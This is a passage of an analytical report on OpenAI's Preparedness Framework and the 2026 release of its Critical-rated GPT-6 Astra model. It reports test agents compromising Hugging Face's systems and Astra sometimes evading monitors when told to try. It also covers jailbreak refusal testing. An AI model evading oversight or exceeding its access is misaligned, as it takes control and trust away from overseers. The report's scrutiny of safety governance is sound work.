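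Any study of a policy's wording is also limited because a company may do more than it has written down or fail to do what it has promised, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge of their own work. If Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI ignored its 2023 promise of independent audits, that promise would have made the old framework look better than version 2 on paper without making anyone safer.

### OpenAI's marks beside other companies

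Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI scored 33% overall, second to Anthropic's 34% and above the median of 18%.

| Criterion | OpenAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis and evaluation, including thresholds | 28% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Setting a risk tolerance | 16% | 22% (Meta) |
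| Risk governance | 35% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Advisory committee | 90% | 90% (OpenAI) |
| Board oversight | 90% | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) |
| External audit | 50% | 90% (G42) |
| Internal audit | 0% | 50% (Microsoft) |

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, ideally stated as both a probability and a severity. OpenAI defines how severe a harm must be to count, but Stelling and colleagues could not find what probability of such harm the company would accept. Their method was more systematic than Stein-Perlman's, but their complaint was much the same. OpenAI got some credit for its thresholds, including a partly numerical one for AI self-improvement, under which sustaining five times the 2024 pace of progress for several months would count as Critical.

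SaferAI's two marks of 90% were for describing bodies such as the SAG and the SSC and their duties. Coggins and colleagues studied the same passages to see whether anyone has to obey these bodies, and found no guarantee of that. SaferAI also saw this weakness. It gave OpenAI 50% on a separate score for the power to challenge management, noting that Leadership can decide without the SAG.

In its latest grades, published in July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C overall, down from C+ in the previous edition, and a C+ for its safety framework, behind only Anthropic's B-. The reviewers assessed the SAG and launch decisions under the framework grade. OpenAI's separate C for governance and accountability covers company structure and whistleblower protections. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the results as a sign that the voluntary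 system was eroding before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

The institute found no clear mapping between OpenAI's capability levels and specific tests or scores. It recommended that OpenAI make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable, commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one, and end Leadership's power to override the SAG.

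## What happened when the framework was tested in 2026

Two events in 2026 tested the September 2024 promise. In May, OpenAI published a second safety framework, so it is no longer clear that the company has a single one. In September, it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical, although version 2 of the Preparedness Framework still had no standard for the safeguards such a model needs.

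### A second framework

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how its practices meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices".

| | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
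|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Harm that counts | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage or losses, from one incident |
| Main risks covered | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
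| Oversight | The SSC | For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited |
| Changes to the text | The SAG recommends and Leadership decides | OpenAI's legal department runs the process; material changes go to the SSC and the Irish board |

The legal document and the Preparedness Framework set very different thresholds for harm. A cyberattack that cost $5 billion would easily meet the legal document's threshold but fall far short of severe harm under the framework. This difference matters less for launches because OpenAI measures the main capabilities on nearly the same scale in both documents. In cybersecurity and biology, Tiers 2 and 3 of the legal document repeat the framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so one set of tests can serve both.

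The risk categories differ more. Manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 when it stopped tracking persuasion, is back in the legal document. The document also has a broad category for loss of control, which covers models that deceive people, evade oversight or resist being shut down. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", sets no capability tiers for it, and prefers to manage the risk mainly by monitoring how people use a model after release. The tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement. The legal document covers more risks than the Preparedness Framework but adds few usable launch criteria.

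The legal document gives the SSC a role that version 2 leaves out. OpenAI must present material updates to the committee "for oversight", and must publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days. These requirements fall short of the approval OpenAI promised in 2024, and they apply only to the legal document.

There is a good case for having two documents. The laws define harm in their own ways and apply to models above certain levels of computing power, while OpenAI wants the Preparedness Framework to cover its practices beyond what the law requires. If OpenAI merged the two, it might make more cautious voluntary commitments to avoid fines for missing them. The Californian law and the European code also came after the 2024 promise, so OpenAI could hardly have planned for their exact requirements.

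Even so, a reader who wants to know which rules apply to a launch now has to consult both documents. The legal one refers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes deployment decisions. OpenAI could have put the legal requirements in an annex to a single framework. The overlap in capability levels makes the two documents reasonably coherent, but "integrated" overstates how closely they are connected.

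### From warning to release in four weeks

OpenAI was already tightening its controls when Astra's test results raised concerns. Agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

- On 7 August, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls.
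- On 18 August, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a wider slowdown in training and promised to revise the Preparedness Framework.
- On 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had paused.
- On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI confirmed that the model was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release.
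- On 3 September it released Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed.

Under the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experts asked Astra to attack a widely used browser and an operating system, and supervised it without offering any ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

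Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI could perhaps have used that result to argue for a High rating. It chose the stricter rating, using its discretion over capability findings in favour of caution, as it had with ChatGPT agent.

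### The missing Critical standard

In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It also said that if a model did reach Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

On 18 August OpenAI was still planning the framework update, and two weeks later it released Astra under the existing framework. OpenAI had written only that it "expected" to make the update, so it missed a stated intention but did not break a rule. But the update was the obvious place to set out what a Critical model would need, and without it OpenAI had to decide that while preparing to launch one.

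It is harder to say whether OpenAI complied with the halt clause. The company did not stop all work on Astra. On 18 August it reported that some training and evaluation of the model met its new requirements and was continuing, while a significant number of other workloads remained paused.

One defence is that the clause did not apply until 1 September because OpenAI had not found Astra to be Critical before then. But in the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. By that approach, the clause would have applied from 7 August unless OpenAI had already specified the Critical standard.

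The closest thing to a published standard is a section of *Path to Astra* headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". It says that OpenAI's safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing attacks on hardened critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, both during development and after release. This is a specification of sorts, and OpenAI may have had a more detailed version internally some weeks earlier. If so, it could reasonably say that it had met the condition for continuing. But OpenAI published these requirements two days before the release, in the same post in which it said Astra was ready, so nobody outside the company could have used them to judge the model beforehand.

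After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI also held back larger runs for future versions of Astra until it had set stricter safety and security standards for their training environment. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

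Only some of this was due to the framework. The two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, while the restrictions of 7 August followed from the possible Critical rating. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". Version 2 requires extra safeguards during the development of a Critical model, but slowing development is a weaker measure than halting it.

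A complete halt might have been a poor idea, since OpenAI needed to keep working with the model to test its safeguards. The 2023 framework allowed for this by exempting work that made a Critical model safer. Version 2's halt clause has no such exemption. OpenAI's selective pause was probably more sensible than its written rule, but the difference between them made the rule a poor guide to what the company would do.

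### Results without a pass mark

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not say what score Astra needed.

The system card doesn't set a pass mark either. OpenAI says it ran these tests on the model alone, without the additional safeguards in its products, and used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, so the results don't mean that 8.5% of real attacks would succeed. It is still hard to conclude that 91.5% was good enough. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol shows progress, but OpenAI had rated that model only High, so beating it is a weak test for a model rated Critical.

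In version 2, OpenAI says it identifies "an efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, so a pass mark should exist. The system card contains a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI says the summary omits some information, including details that could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a fair reason to withhold the methods behind successful jailbreaks, but a weaker reason to withhold the required refusal rate, which would tell an attacker very little about how to get round the safeguards.

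OpenAI publishes thresholds for some of its capability tests. On a set of virology questions, for example, it treats a score of 31%, which is based on human experts' performance, as a sign of High capability. Astra scored about 56%. In biology, Astra passed three of the four thresholds for High and none of the four for Critical. OpenAI described most of the Critical thresholds as preliminary, and three of those four tests were new, but readers can still see how close the model came. For cybersecurity, the system card includes a definition of Critical and many test results, but no score that would indicate Critical capability.

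Some safeguards did work as gates. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, and a period of restricted access after those tests before staff could use the model more widely. It also hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that it then had to address.

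OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber skills. Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved creating a demonstration attack with default access, and 92% with the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders. How well the limit works for such tasks therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI vets people, and the company has published no standard for how reliable that vetting must be.

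OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes escape detection when testers told it to try. The company said it would not accept further deterioration "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It did not say what this limit was either, but promised to share more about its approach in the coming months.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing how well overseers could monitor Astra when it worked as an agent. Version 2 did not require OpenAI to wait for those tests.

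All this partly supports Stein-Perlman's complaint, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, that "sufficiently minimize" means very little. OpenAI used that phrase to justify releasing its most dangerous model so far, and readers could not tell what would have counted as insufficient.

Launches of models rated High have become easier to predict because earlier launches provide some of the detail that the framework lacks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September, it rated both High in biology and cybersecurity and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors. Astra had no precedent, so it depended much more on criteria that OpenAI had written down in advance.

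### Who approved Astra

According to the system card, the Safeguards Report informed a recommendation by the SAG and a decision by OpenAI's leadership that the safeguards were sufficient. This is the procedure in version 2. The SSC has no role in OpenAI's account of the decision, and the company's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the committee.

The SSC may well have been closely involved, since management was supposed to brief it on major releases. But its views on Astra would have been especially useful to the public, because OpenAI was releasing its first Critical model before updating the framework. The SSC was also the only body at OpenAI that was both independent of management and able to halt the launch. OpenAI could have disclosed that the committee had reviewed the evidence without revealing anything sensitive.

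### The promise to revise the framework

On 18 August OpenAI said it would update the Preparedness Framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards "together across training and deployment". This plan closely resembles its 2024 promise of an integrated safety and security framework covering model development and monitoring.

The resemblance suggests that OpenAI did not consider version 2 complete. It acknowledged, for instance, that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools. For the moment, it was publishing its new requirements for training in blog posts, outside both frameworks. However, version 2 had already combined security with safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Stronger models had also made training itself more dangerous, so some of the revision would have been necessary even if OpenAI had fully kept its 2024 promise.

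The August statement is also narrower than the earlier one. In it, OpenAI did not mention SSC approval or success criteria for launches, and again gave no deadline.

Press coverage tended to focus on OpenAI's admission that its old rules were inadequate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its rulebook was outdated and was "rewriting the whole thing". OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the new approach would build on the current framework and extend beyond it. But eWeek was right on the main point, that OpenAI no longer considered version 2 enough for the models it was building.

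OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including an update to the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave, but no revised framework. On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. These are much the same subjects as those of the promised revision, but OpenAI presents the post as an explanation of how it manages risk, not as a new edition of the framework.

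OpenAI moved faster on another part of its August statement, its intention to involve external organisations. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The arrangements include procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings, as well as work on OpenAI's premises. They could make OpenAI's claims about its next Critical model easier to check, but they came too late for Astra's release.

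### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 OpenAI was also reported to have disbanded its preparedness team, which it denied. The dispute is relevant to the 2024 promise because OpenAI said then that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to support the integrated framework.

OpenAI's documents contain only indirect evidence about whether it still had a separate preparedness team. In May, OpenAI listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, so the post existed then. In September it published extensive preparedness tests of Astra, which shows that somebody was still doing the work. But OpenAI could have published much the same results if it had closed the team and spread its duties among others.
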